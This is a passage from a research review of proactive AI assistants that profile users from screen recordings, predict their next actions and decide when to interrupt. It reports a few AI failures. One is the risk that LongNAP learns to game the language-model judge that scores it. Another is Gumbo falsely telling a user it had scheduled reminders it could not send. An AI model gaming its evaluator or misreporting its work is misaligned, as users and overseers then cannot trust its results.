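Five other people then let the software record their screens for five days, and an assistant built on the profile offered suggestions on the last four. They judged 79% of the sampled propositions accurate, and the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues describe these propositions as calibrated too, but that is hard to accept, since giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5 would have done slightly better and giving every one 0.79 would have scored about 0.17. The error again came from underconfidence. If the confidence scores are consistently too low, developers could rescale them, but finding the right correction would take far more than five people.

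The participants were also not typical users. Most people in the email study came from an academic institution, and those in the screen study were acquaintances of the researchers or of their acquaintances. The ethics board had limited the screen study to five people in case the assistant made mistakes. Shaikh and colleagues expect their results to apply best to technical users who are already familiar with AI.

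Some of the errors would be hard for a program to catch. The model occasionally invented applications that weren't on the user's computer, or connected unrelated propositions. In the wedding example, it might mistake a search for conference flights for wedding travel. It also assigned high confidence to a handful of false propositions.

Other errors came from the source of the data. Some profiles built from email focused too much on a person's finances, one hobby or a recent purchase, and spam put false entries into at least one. One participant said the emails in that account didn't represent their life. Screen recording covers more, but it still misses whatever happens on a phone or in person. If the friend called to say that the wedding was off, the assistant would keep recommending a suit until something about the cancellation appeared on the screen.

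The design also accepts other kinds of data, though each new source that fills a gap records more of the person's life. The first author added exercise logs and step counts from a phone, and the model inferred, with a confidence of 0.6, that the author was putting a paper deadline ahead of exercise.

### Systems that build on this design

A GUM mostly describes what people do. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reuse its screen recorder but try to infer why people do it. Their system gives a reasoning model all the observations from one day and prompts it to group those that recur or conflict, then infer a motive for each group. A single observation can belong to several groups. The system then repeats the process on the results from several days, which helps separate lasting motives from those tied to one setting. This method can connect observations that share no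 words, which a search for similar text would miss.

The GUM recorded that one participant used a website with a work timer as part of his routine. The new system inferred that his use of productivity tools was a sign that he meant to work, and that he often turned to them only after tasks had piled up.

Nine people gave 174 ratings of statements from the two systems, on a scale from −3 to 3. The new system's statements scored higher for revealing something important about who the person was (1.17 on average, against −0.37 for the GUM's) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The accuracy difference was not statistically significant, but a study of nine people could easily have missed a real drop. No one rated statements written about another participant, so it's unclear how many of the deeper statements would have seemed true of almost anybody.

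Inferring motives also introduces new errors. In a second study, the system treated the time one man spent cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time, but not that this was bad. A student recorded during spring break got a profile that described her as she was that week. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system tends to overinterpret.

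Shao and colleagues use the GUM method for the long-term memory of their desktop assistant, Coco. A model writes short updates on what the user is doing and periodically turns them into propositions, each linked to the updates it came from. Coco retrieves the latest updates by date and the most relevant propositions by meaning, so recent events don't displace older facts that still hold.

On a benchmark made from recordings of computer use, Coco was worse at judging when to offer help after the researchers removed the context it fetches from memory. In tests on long conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering the questions, the memory raised accuracy from 38% to 83% on the longest histories and from 54% to 84% on a shorter version of the same benchmark. On another benchmark, LongMemEval, accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, which suggests that condensing a record can lose details the model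 would have used.

Shao and colleagues also point out that users never confirm a GUM's propositions. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) adapts the method to chat messages and lets people inspect the resulting inferences, prioritizing those the model rates as most sensitive.

### Rival designs

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) describes a method that starts with a timed list of a person's clicks, scrolls, typing and changes of page or tab while browsing the web. A model infers beliefs that would explain these actions, then combines those beliefs into a persona, which another program can use to rank products or predict personality scores. The method assumes that people act rationally on what they believe and what they can see. Mistakes and passing moods violate that assumption, as they did for inferences from choices.

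Another option is to skip the profile and search the screenshots directly. *StreamEmbed* (2026) tests this with more than 10,000 questions about three screen histories, two from human workers and one from an AI agent. The longest covers 117 days and contains about 63,500 screenshots. A search can return a friend's original invitation, with the date and place as the friend wrote them, rather than a language model's possibly mistaken summary. But it doesn't infer that the user needs a suit for the event, and it requires keeping the screenshots.

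Histories of that length also matter for written profiles, because five days is too short to show whether a profile keeps up as a person changes. *DynamicMem* (2026) tests this with app logs averaging over 2 million tokens per user. The memory system answers questions at five quarterly checkpoints, each time using only the logs up to that date. The correct answer to a question about the user's current workout routine generally changes from one checkpoint to the next, so a system that never replaces old entries will get it wrong.

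OpenAI's Chronicle preview used AI agents to summarise screenshots into text files of memories, which users could read and edit, according to OpenAI's *Chronicle*. That documentation doesn't mention confidence scores, and without them a guess in such a file can look the same as a fact. On 13 August 2026, OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, an opt-in feature for Mac computers, according to Hall (2026) in *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*.

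According to *Mac 版 ChatGPT 新增 Computer History AI 功能* (杨, 2026), Computer History uses the Mac's accessibility functions to record clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between applications, and turns them into memories and a timeline. It takes no screenshots. The NAPsack test used clicks and keystrokes only alongside screenshots, so it gives little idea of how well they work without the images. If a user reads an invitation but never answers it, the record might contain only a click and a change of window.

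## Predicting the user's next actions

Researchers were predicting what computer users would do next long before programs could write profiles of them. In *Prediction and Discovery of Users' Desktop Behavior*, Madani, Bui and Yeh (2009) used 303,628 commands that 168 people had typed into the Unix operating system. Their program predicted each command in full, including any file names. For each clue, such as the previous command or the current folder, it kept a weight for every command that had followed that clue before. It added up the weights and ranked the commands by their totals. If the right command did not come out clearly ahead, the program raised the weights for that command and lowered the others. Its first choice was right 30% of the time, and the right command was in its top five 51% of the time. A plain list of the last five different commands contained the right one 42% of the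 time, so much of the program's success came from people repeating themselves.

The program could choose only among commands the user had typed before, and on average 17% of a user's commands were new. It also had to keep learning to stay accurate. When Madani and colleagues stopped the learning after the first 1,000 to 2,000 of one computer scientist's roughly 8,000 commands, accuracy fell, eventually below that of the plain list.

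A language model can predict an action that the user has never taken before, because it writes the prediction in words instead of picking it from a list. *SummAct* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a related problem, recognising what a user is trying to do. Earlier systems sorted behaviour into fixed categories, such as 12 office tasks. SummAct reads a series of clicks and selections and writes a sentence describing the user's goal, such as finding a restaurant in Boston with pickup available at 5 p.m.

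### The task

Shaikh and colleagues define next action prediction over a stream of events. Each event, e, is an action described in words, together with any screenshots from that moment. Given the last k events up to time t, the model has to write the next h:

(e at t−k+1, …, e at t) → (e at t+1, …, e at t+h)

If a user snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02, an assistant could reasonably predict that they will snooze it once more, then dismiss it and open the phone.

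In the experiments, the model received the last 16 events (k) and predicted the next 8 (h). Shaikh and colleagues put the average event at about 15 seconds, so the model used roughly four minutes of recent activity to predict the next two. (Their totals for screen time and actions imply an average closer to 18 seconds, which makes little difference.) Two minutes is enough for an assistant to open the right file or start a draft, but too short for it to plan the user's afternoon.

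Shaikh and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, as a judge to compare the eight predicted actions with the eight real ones and score their similarity from 0 to 1. Checking for an exact match would be useless because thousands of different actions could come next, and each can be worded in many ways.

### From recordings to a list of actions

The model learns from a long list of real actions, which no user would write by hand. NAPsack produces the list by captioning screenshots taken around each burst of clicking, scrolling or typing. Keystrokes belong to the same burst if they are at most half a second apart, and a burst of typing can last up to six seconds. The software sends the screenshots and inputs in groups of 60 frames to a vision-language model, which writes one caption for neighbouring frames that belong to the same action.

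Shaikh and colleagues compared four versions of this process in their half-hour caption test, using the judge's score and the share of human comparisons each won.

| Version | Score | Comparisons won | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session captioned in one request | 0.48 | 19.2% | 295 MB |
| Session split into groups of 60 frames | 0.57 | 45.4% | 295 MB |
| Split, keeping only frames around an input | 0.60 | 49.6% | 76 MB |
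| Split and filtered, with clicks and keystrokes added | 0.70 | 85.8% | 76 MB |

Splitting helps because vision-language models tend to lose details in long inputs. The gain in score from dropping idle frames is within the margin of error.

The researchers wrote the human descriptions by taking the best captions from the tool's four versions and correcting them by hand. A person correcting a caption may leave in wording or omissions that they would not have produced themselves, so all four scores could be somewhat too high.

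To train a predictor, Shaikh and colleagues used screenshots from the Human Screenome Project, which had collected about 170 million of them from the phones of 257 American adults. The researchers picked 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day between 16 March and 12 April 2021. Their 1.9 million screenshots covered 1,837 hours of use, and NAPsack turned them into 359,219 captioned actions. The activities included gaming, shopping, banking, messaging and social media.

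These recordings contain no taps or keystrokes, so NAPsack couldn't find bursts. Instead, it dropped any screenshot that looked nearly identical to the one before. The score of 0.70 doesn't apply to captions made this way. The nearest equivalent in the table is 0.60, which comes from a desktop computer rather than a phone.

### How LongNAP makes a prediction

Shaikh and colleagues built LongNAP (Long-context Next Action Predictor) to predict a user's next actions. It is based on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with about 7 billion weights. LongNAP's memory stores past observations, each paired with the reasoning the model generated at the time.

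In the example of the researcher whose paper reviews have just arrived, LongNAP first reads the last 16 actions, with screenshots for the latest two, and writes brief reasoning about the current situation. At this point its prediction is only generic, that the user may revise the paper.

The software then uses that reasoning as a search query. It scores the relevance of earlier entries with BM25, the word-matching formula that General User Models also use, and multiplies each score by exp(−0.5 × age in days). An entry keeps about 22% of its score after three days and 3% after a week. From the ten best matches, the software picks five that differ from one another. In the example, these include notes that the user puts off writing, prefers Slack and divides work among coauthors.

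LongNAP reasons again with these notes in its prompt and predicts eight actions, such as scrolling through the experiment log, opening Slack and messaging the coauthors.

After the user acts, the judge scores the prediction against what the user did, and training adjusts the weights. The experiments used recordings that already contained the user's next actions, so nobody had to wait. The software only had to hide everything after the moment of prediction.

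### How the scores change the weights

Such a system is difficult to train because the judge gives its score only at the end, so a low score doesn't show whether the wrong query, a misleading note or a bad final guess caused the poor prediction. Shaikh and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that works without this information.

For each moment in the recording, LongNAP makes four complete attempts, each with its own reasoning, search and prediction. Some randomness in how the model chooses its words makes the attempts differ. The judge sees all four together and scores them. Suppose the scores come out like this:

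| Predicted actions | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|
| Watches videos on YouTube | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Rereads the reviews, then answers other email | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Opens the experiment log, then returns to email | 0.30 | 0 |
| Opens the experiment log, then messages coauthors on Slack | 0.60 | +0.30 |

The average is 0.30. Training then moves the weights according to:

change in weights ∝ sum over attempts of (score − average) × ∇ log P(attempt)

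P(attempt) is the probability that the model would produce that attempt, and ∇ log P(attempt) is the direction in which to move the weights to make it more likely. The fourth attempt has a positive difference, so training makes everything the model wrote in it more likely, including the search query. It makes the first two less likely and leaves the third alone. Some versions of GRPO also divide the differences by their standard deviation. One update changes very little, but over thousands of moments, useful queries appear more often in the high-scoring attempts, so the model learns to write more of them.

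Comparing attempts at the same moment also accounts for some moments being harder to predict than others. A score of 0.30 is poor when the user is halfway through a form, but may be good when they are about to switch to something new. If all four attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from that moment.

The software saves to memory the reasoning behind the best of the four attempts, where later searches can find it. Training therefore goes through the recordings in chronological order, making up to ten passes and emptying the memory after each one. The text that a search returns doesn't count as the model's own writing, so training doesn't push the model to reproduce it.

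During training, the reasoning before the search shrank to an average of about ten tokens and came to resemble a search query, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube". The reasoning before the prediction stayed longer, at about 85 tokens, and often described the user's habits. Shaikh and colleagues didn't test whether these descriptions are true or whether the model actually based its predictions on them.

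They have also released PowerNAP, a version that trains continuously while the person works and discards each batch of data after using it. Continuous training suits this task because, as Madani and colleagues found, a predictor gets worse when it stops learning. Another demo, SleepWalk, passes the predictions to an agent that carries them out, but the system may correctly predict something the user would rather not do, such as procrastinate.

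### Results

Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate LongNAP for each of the 20 people on the first two weeks of that person's data, used the third week to choose the best version, and tested it on the fourth. They compared it with two models that received only a prompt, with or without relevant past actions found by a search, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the same small model to reproduce the text of the next actions. The last column comes from a separate check in which two of the researchers chose which of two methods' predictions was closer to the real actions, making 300 comparisons in total.

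| Method | Mean score from the judge | Human comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with past actions | 0.27 | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.26 | 55.0% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 29.5% |
| Qwen with past actions | 0.20 | 45.0% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 33.0% |

LongNAP scored higher than every alternative for all 20 people. Supervised fine-tuning used the same data and starting model, but gained only 0.03 over the untrained model. One likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning rewards the exact wording of the caption, while the judge gives credit for any description of a similar action.

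An average score doesn't show how often a prediction is good enough to use. Shaikh and colleagues counted a prediction as well aligned if it scored at least 0.5, and 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions did. When the model made 20 predictions for the same moment, at least one reached 0.5 in 36.3% of cases, but an assistant would still need a way to identify which one.

Predictions tend to be less accurate when the 20 disagree. The researchers measured disagreement by turning each prediction into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculating how widely the 20 were spread, with a narrow spread counting as high confidence. Among the most confident tenth of cases for each user, 25.9% of predictions were well aligned, compared with 10.3% when confidence was low. If an assistant acted only on its most confident predictions, about three-quarters of them would therefore still not be well aligned.

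To test which parts of LongNAP matter, the researchers removed them one at a time for five of the users. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.30 without the written reasoning, to 0.32 without the memory search, and to 0.34 when training went through the data in random order. The memory made little difference for two of the five users, and for one of them the score was slightly higher without it. Even without memory, the trained model scored higher than Gemini, which averaged about 0.25 for the same people. Much of LongNAP's advantage therefore comes from training on one person's behaviour, and the memory adds to it.

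This helps explain why the method does less well with people it wasn't trained on. When Shaikh and colleagues trained a single LongNAP model on ten people and tested it on five others, each with their own memory, it averaged about 0.26, against 0.23 for Gemini given past actions. LongNAP beat Gemini for three of the five and roughly matched it for the other two. Ten people is a very small training set, so a model trained on thousands might do much better. For now, the results suggest that a new user would need to supply about two weeks of recordings to get most of the benefit.

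LongNAP's scores for individual people ranged from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two people with the highest scores used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, and LongNAP beat Gemini by only 0.04 for this person, 0.46 to 0.42. The lead was 0.15 for somebody who looked at houses on a map during the day and switched between social media apps at night. The model has more to learn from a person with several distinct routines than from a person with only one.

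### What a score of 0.38 means

A prediction can score well and still be of little use to an assistant. In one real example from the paper, the user watches a cricket match in full screen and leaves it twice to check an experiment dashboard. The model predicted the cricket but neither visit to the dashboard, and kept adding clicks on a television channel's logo. The visits were the only part an assistant could have helped with, yet the prediction scored 0.42, which is above LongNAP's average.

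Scores can also be harsh. In another example, the user clicked on eight price markers on a map of properties, but the model had predicted that they would scroll through the map, set a price filter and open a listing. The prediction scored 0.20, even though it was right that the user would keep looking for a home.

A prediction can also meet the 0.5 threshold with some details wrong. Shaikh and colleagues give an example rated 0.6 in which the model predicts that the user will open an experiment dashboard, adjust a chart and inspect the figures. The user opens the dashboard but clicks on a different chart and then moves to another program. The prediction is good enough for deciding which window to have ready, but not for carrying out the next step on the user's behalf.

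A more serious problem is that Gemini 3.0 Flash scored the predictions in both training and testing. LongNAP was the only method in the comparison trained on this judge's scores, and reinforcement learning tends to produce whatever a judge scores highly, whether or not it makes the prediction better. For example, the model might learn to predict vague actions that are rarely wrong. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could lead to this.

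The human comparison is a partial check on the judge's scores. LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons, which would be unlikely if it had only learned to score well with the judge, and people ranked the top three methods in the same order as the judge. But they put supervised fine-tuning last, whereas the judge put it ahead of both prompted versions of Qwen, so the judge isn't reliable about small differences. The raters had also built the system. And they only chose the closer of two predictions, which can show that LongNAP's predictions are better than the alternatives but not that they are good.

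The "real" actions are captions written by a model. If the captioner regularly mislabels actions in some app, LongNAP can learn to predict the wrong label and be scored as correct. Shaikh and colleagues used Google's Gemini models both to write the captions and to judge the predictions, so the captioner and the judge may make the same mistakes. Any similarity in wording should also have helped Gemini's own predictions, but those still scored well below LongNAP's.

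The phone recordings date from spring 2021, before anyone in the study could have used ChatGPT. Phone use consists largely of scrolling and tapping in one app at a time, but most proactive assistants are supposed to help people at a desk, who move between documents, windows and messages. Some of the numbers could also be too low, because the scores were still rising when the researchers ran out of budget, and both Google and the makers of Qwen have since released newer models.

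### How much is repetition?

Shaikh and colleagues didn't report how well a program would do by always predicting that the user will keep doing the same thing. The plain list of recent Unix commands shows why that comparison matters. *NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes it, though on different data. One volunteer wore camera glasses for 126 days and recorded about 800 hours of daily life, including what was on their phone and laptop screens. A model described the recordings at five levels of detail, from actions of about five seconds to activities of about 40 minutes. The researchers added recordings of six other people.

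Leading models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek received the 50 most recent events and had to predict the next one or the next ten. Each model made three attempts, and only the best counted. Scores range from 0 for a random guess to 1 for a perfect match, so they can't be compared directly with LongNAP's.

| Predictor | Next event | Next ten events |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 0.32–0.34 | 0.18–0.19 |
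| Repeating the most recent events | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Predicting only repetition scored more than half as high as the models for one event and about three quarters as high for ten. Repetition probably also accounts for part of LongNAP's 0.38, especially for the person who filled in surveys.

Meng and colleagues suggest that models do badly because they predict that a person will continue what they are already doing. But people break off when something catches their eye. In one recording, a participant in a discussion about crafts stops to handle a nearby object, goes back to the discussion, then leaves it again to look at some flowers. A notification can have the same effect on a phone or computer, and the previous four minutes may contain no sign that it is coming.

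The models were best at predicting the next single event when events lasted about 7 to 24 minutes on average. Shorter actions contain more accidental detail, such as a glance at the phone. LongNAP's 15-second actions are relatively noisy, so it may be easier to predict what someone will be working on for the next quarter of an hour than to predict their next few taps.

Adding more history helped little. For short actions, scores stopped rising after a few recent events and then fell as the researchers added more. For longer activities, scores kept rising with more events before levelling off. An agent that could browse the person's older records did no better overall than models that saw only 50 events. In Shaikh and colleagues' test, Gemini also gained little from past actions, with its score rising from 0.26 to 0.27, but LongNAP's score fell by 0.06 without its memory. The most likely explanation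 is that a model has to be trained to search one person's history before that history helps much, though the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

Meng and colleagues also tested AI judges. Four people ranked predictions by how close they were to what happened, and four language models agreed with those rankings 88% to 91% of the time, slightly more than the people agreed with one another (86%). This makes an AI judge a reasonable choice for comparing ordinary predictions, but it is little evidence of how reliable the judge would be for a model trained to raise its scores.

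### Predictions on desktop computers

The extra work caused by a wrong prediction is easier to see in spreadsheets. In *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets*, Agrawal, Le and colleagues (2026) built 52 sequences, totalling 11,907 actions, that each recreate a finished spreadsheet from an empty one. After every action, a model may suggest what comes next. If a simulated user accepts the suggestion, the software removes the steps it completed from the user's remaining actions and adds any needed to undo its mistakes. A suggestion that adds two correct borders but colours the wrong cell saves two actions and adds one.

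GPT-5 saved the simulated user 27% of their actions, or 33% when it reasoned before answering. A model with only 360 million weights, trained on artificial sequences, also reached 27%. But when the user accepted suggestions without being strict about accuracy, the work increased by 19%. Offering suggestions after every fourth action instead of after every action cut the saving from 27% to 17%.

Agrawal and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy by giving four newer models two tries each at every step. Together, the models correctly predicted 68% of the changes at some point. The remaining 32% were presumably changes that nobody could predict from the spreadsheet so far, such as the entry of a new number. Neither figure depends much on knowing the user, because the researchers reconstructed the sequences of changes from finished files, without any user history.

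Several of the larger datasets are partly artificial. *Act2Intention* (2026) contains more than 700,000 phone actions in 52 apps, some collected and some generated automatically. *FOCAL* (2026) tests a desktop activity logger on sessions assembled from recordings of separate tasks, including 100 sessions in which one task interrupts another.

Artificial data can get the rhythm of real work wrong. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, recorded more than 500 hours of ordinary computer use, mostly by students, and looked at when they turned to an AI model. The students did so in bursts, with many short gaps between uses and a few very long ones. The researchers measured this with a burstiness score:

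B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. The students scored 0.787, so the standard deviation was more than eight times the average. When Tang and colleagues gave a language model the same points in time and asked it to decide when a user would turn to AI, its choices scored only 0.166. A predictor trained on the model's choices would learn to expect requests at far more regular intervals than people make them. In Tang and colleagues' tests, training on the real recordings worked substantially better than training on artificial ones.

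ProAgentBench focuses on predicting when a person will want help and what they will ask for. This is narrower than predicting what they will do next, but closer to what an assistant needs to know. Shao and colleagues built the same kind of prediction into Coco, their desktop assistant, which ten people used on their own computers for a week. At night and during idle periods, Coco could revise its instructions based on how the user had responded, without changing the model's weights.

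The researchers scored Coco with F1, which is high only if most of its offers are welcome and it catches most of the moments when the user wants help. A thumbs up counted as a success, a thumbs down or a dismissal as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a miss. The average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. Six of the ten users got no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six got at least one later. The true scores are probably lower, because the data didn't include times when a user wanted help but didn't ask for it. The study also had no comparison group using a version that didn't adapt, so some of the rise could have come from people learning what Coco was good for.

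## Deciding when to interrupt and when to act unasked

An assistant can predict a person's next action correctly and still be wrong to offer help with it. Suppose it predicts that the researcher with the new reviews is about to message the coauthors on Slack, which will take half a minute. If an offer to write the message takes ten seconds to read and breaks the researcher's concentration, it may waste more time than it saves. The researcher may also prefer to choose the words.

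Knowing what a person likes is also not enough to judge whether the time is right. Shaikh and colleagues give an example in which the General User Model paper's first author, a few hours from a deadline, asked Llama 3.3 whether this was a good time for a film. The model answered yes and recommended several. With the author's profile in the prompt, its answer took the deadline into account. When the researchers removed everything about the deadline from the profile, the model recommended films again, this time ones better suited to the author.

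### The interruption rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats whether to act, ask, or do nothing as a decision under uncertainty. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who later worked on General User Models, tested the idea with LookOut, an add-on for the company's email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on how much each option would help or hinder the user, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

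There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the software either offers it or doesn't. Shaikh and colleagues assign a value to each in Gumbo, the assistant they built on General User Models. Welcome help brings a benefit, B. A needless interruption has a cost, C_FP (for "false positive"), and so does a failure to offer help that the user wanted, C_FN ("false negative"). Staying silent when the user wants nothing has a value of zero. If P is the probability that the user wants help, then:

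expected value of interrupting = P × B − (1 − P) × C_FP

expected value of staying silent = −P × C_FN

Interrupting is the better choice when the first value is higher than the second. Collecting the terms that contain P gives P × (B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, or:

P > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

With B = 6, C_FP = 3 and C_FN = 1, the threshold is 3/10, or 0.30. The assistant should therefore sometimes speak up even when the user probably doesn't want help, because the benefit of useful help outweighs the harm of a needless pop-up.

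The threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do. In the wedding example, an assistant could help with the suit in several ways. The values for harm here are illustrative, and B and C_FN stay at 6 and 1.

| What the assistant does | Cost if unwanted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a shop that rents suits | 3 | 0.30 |
| Reserves a suit, with free cancellation | 6 | 0.46 |
| Buys a suit that the shop won't take back | 30 | 0.81 |

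The user can ignore an unwanted suggestion, but they have to notice an unwanted reservation and cancel it, and they can't undo a nonrefundable purchase. If the assistant used the same confidence threshold for all of these, it would either make too few suggestions or spend the user's money too readily.

These thresholds compare acting with doing nothing, but an assistant can also ask first. Suppose that asking before buying the suit has a value of 5 instead of 6 if the user wants it, because they have to answer, and a value of -3 if they don't. Asking is then better than doing nothing when P is above 0.33, while buying without asking is better than asking only when P is above 0.96. Buying unasked saves the user from answering one question but risks the price of the suit. For an irreversible action, the choice is therefore usually between asking and doing nothing.

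Designers can also make mistakes less harmful. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut withdrew it after a wait that depended on how likely they were to want help. Horvitz also recommends considering whether to delay an offer until it would be less distracting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes related work on notifications that weighs a message's importance and the consequences of delaying it against the user's current state of attention. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes the whole problem as deciding who should act, when, and how strongly.

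### Gumbo's suggestions

The rule requires four numbers for each suggestion, and earlier systems had no general way to get them. Gumbo gets them from a language model. When Gumbo adds a proposition to the user's profile, such as that the user is probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago, it retrieves related ones, such as that the user owns no formal wear and has a tight budget. Llama 3.3 then writes five suggestions and estimates how likely the user is to find each one valuable. In response to another prompt, it rates the benefit and the two costs from 1 to 10.

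Two features of these estimates could distort the rule. The prompt defines the benefit as how helpful the assistance would be, and the cost of missing it as how badly the user would do without it. These overlap, and counting the overlap twice lowers the threshold. The scale also stops at 10. With B = 6 and C_FN = 1, the highest possible threshold is 10/17, or 0.59, which is below the 0.81 needed for buying a suit. Gumbo avoids this problem by carrying out a suggestion in advance only if doing so has no irreversible side effects, so it may search for rental shops but not place an order.

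Too many suggestions still got through. The rule applies to each one separately and doesn't account for a fifth pop-up in the same minute being more annoying than the first. Shaikh and colleagues therefore limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute, which still allows 480 in an eight-hour day.

In the five-day trial of screen recording, the five participants rated 25% of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale), and each was excited about at least one. One participant was planning a move with a roommate. Gumbo worked backwards from the move-in date, accounted for the budget and identified moving companies, although half the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. Gumbo also wrote step-by-step instructions for another participant, who had never managed to turn on notifications in Gmail.

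Participants labelled another 20.69% as on track but failed in execution. Gumbo prepared an outline connecting a podcast to one participant's research without having listened to the podcast. The connections were worthless, but the outline got the participant to finally listen to it. In a potentially more harmful failure, Gumbo told someone who wanted to follow a basketball game during work that it had scheduled reminders, though it had no way to send them.

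The interruption rule assumes that every suggestion the user accepts will work. If a fifth of accepted suggestions produced nothing, the average benefit would drop from 6 to 4.8 and the threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.34. A false report of success would raise it further, because the user stops watching for something they think the assistant is handling.

Many of the poorer suggestions matched what the user needed but came too late. Gumbo offered to do things that the user was already finishing or had already done. It did better with a participant who enjoyed planning trips, offering a few ideas for a honeymoon schedule instead of a complete plan.

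A quarter is a respectable share for an assistant making unrequested suggestions, but the trial can't show how much the interruption rule contributed, because no participant used a version without the rule and nobody rated the suggestions it held back.

### How Coco learns when to speak

Gumbo relies on a model's guesses about costs, while Coco, Shao and colleagues' desktop assistant, learns from how the user responded to earlier offers of help. Its observer, a vision-language model that runs on the user's machine, receives recent screenshots, clicks and keystrokes every few seconds, along with relevant entries from memory and the user's reactions to recent suggestions. It writes a short description of what is happening, the user's probable goal and a reason for or against helping, then answers yes or no to offering help. Its instructions are to answer yes only when the benefit clearly outweighs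 the cost of interrupting. These instructions put Horvitz's comparison into words, but the observer gives no separate estimates of benefit and cost that could be checked.

If the answer is yes, Coco shows a small pop-up that describes the opportunity in a few words, with a button marked "Help me with this". Coco shows the full suggestion only if the user clicks the button. Otherwise the pop-up disappears, so a user who doesn't need the help only has to glance at it.

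Coco treats a click as evidence that the offer was right and anything else as evidence that it was wrong. The model then corrects its wrong decisions, and the corrected records become training examples. Coco can learn from these examples by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. Alternatively, it can use prompt adaptation, in which a model compares its decisions with the corrected ones and edits a list of up to 50 written rules about the user.

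Shao and colleagues warn that learning from these reactions alone could teach Coco to stop offering help. An observer that makes no offers gets no rejections, but it also gets no evidence that the user ever wanted help, so it would not learn to start offering again.

To prevent this, Coco searches its records for missed opportunities to help. If the user asks for help after Coco decided to stay silent, Coco counts that decision as a mistake. A model also checks the records for other signs of need, such as the user opening another AI tool. At least three observations must support each opportunity, and a typo or a single failed command isn't enough. The model then looks for the earliest moment when Coco was silent and the need was already apparent, without using what happened afterwards. If its confidence is at least 0.75, the moment becomes an example of when to help.

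Some of these examples will be wrong, since somebody who opens a chatbot may like having help available but dislike a program offering it unasked. The user's reaction to the next offer can correct the mistake, but only by interrupting the user again.

Coco's rules grew more specific during one researcher's own week with it. By the second day, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant it could help. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a TODO but not when they were scrolling through to check the document. By the seventh, it also distinguished between writing something new, when the researcher welcomed help, and adding material they had already verified, which they preferred to do alone.

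### What Coco's scores measure

The F1 score for Coco's timing combines two quantities:

precision = welcome offers / all offers

recall = welcome offers / all moments when the user wanted help

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An assistant that makes ten offers, five of them welcome, and misses five other opportunities has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5. If it made only one offer, which was welcome, and missed the other nine opportunities, its precision would be 1 but its F1 only 0.18. F1 is therefore low for an assistant that rarely offers help, even if its offers are always welcome. But F1 gives needless interruptions and missed opportunities equal weight, while the interruption rule allows for users who mind one much more than the other.

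Coco reached an F1 score of 0.515 by the end of the week-long study, which means about half of its offers were welcome if false alarms and misses were equally common. Unreported misses inflate this score, but Coco also counted every unclicked pop-up as a false alarm, even if the user had left the room, which lowers the score.

One participant's experience suggests that an assistant can help in ways F1 doesn't measure. While she was learning new material, Coco offered to write quiz questions about it. She kept using them, and Coco became better at judging when to offer. The quizzes gave her more work, but they helped her learn.

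Shao and colleagues also built a synthetic benchmark from recordings of 108 long computer tasks. They used an AI model, Kimi K2.6, to simulate four users with different attitudes to help and label whether each would want it at a given moment. They kept a label only if two more runs produced the same one, and people reviewed the labels that marked help as wanted. The table gives F1 scores on the 1,000 test moments for Qwen-3.5-9B, the model used in the week-long study, before and after prompt adaptation. The last column gives the score an assistant would get by offering help at every moment, calculated from how often each user wanted it.

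| Simulated user | Before | After | Always offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over whole tasks and reviews the results | 0.139 | 0.809 | 0.895 |
| Wants repetitive work automated | 0.037 | 0.523 | 0.590 |
| Wants drafts to edit and few notifications | 0.177 | 0.212 | 0.223 |
| Wants to learn by doing | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.068 |
| Average | 0.186 | 0.483 | 0.444 |

After adaptation, Coco made the right decision at 78% of moments, up from 65%, and its average F1 score more than doubled. An assistant that constantly offered help would have been right only about a third of the time, yet its average F1 score would have been almost as high as Coco's, and its score would have been higher with three of the four users. F1 doesn't reflect how much better Coco is because it doesn't count correct decisions to stay silent when the user wants nothing.

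The improvement came with more interruptions. The model offered help at about 5% of the moments when the simulated user didn't want it before adaptation, and at 25% afterwards. Shao and colleagues call the false alarm rate "slightly higher", which understates a fivefold increase.

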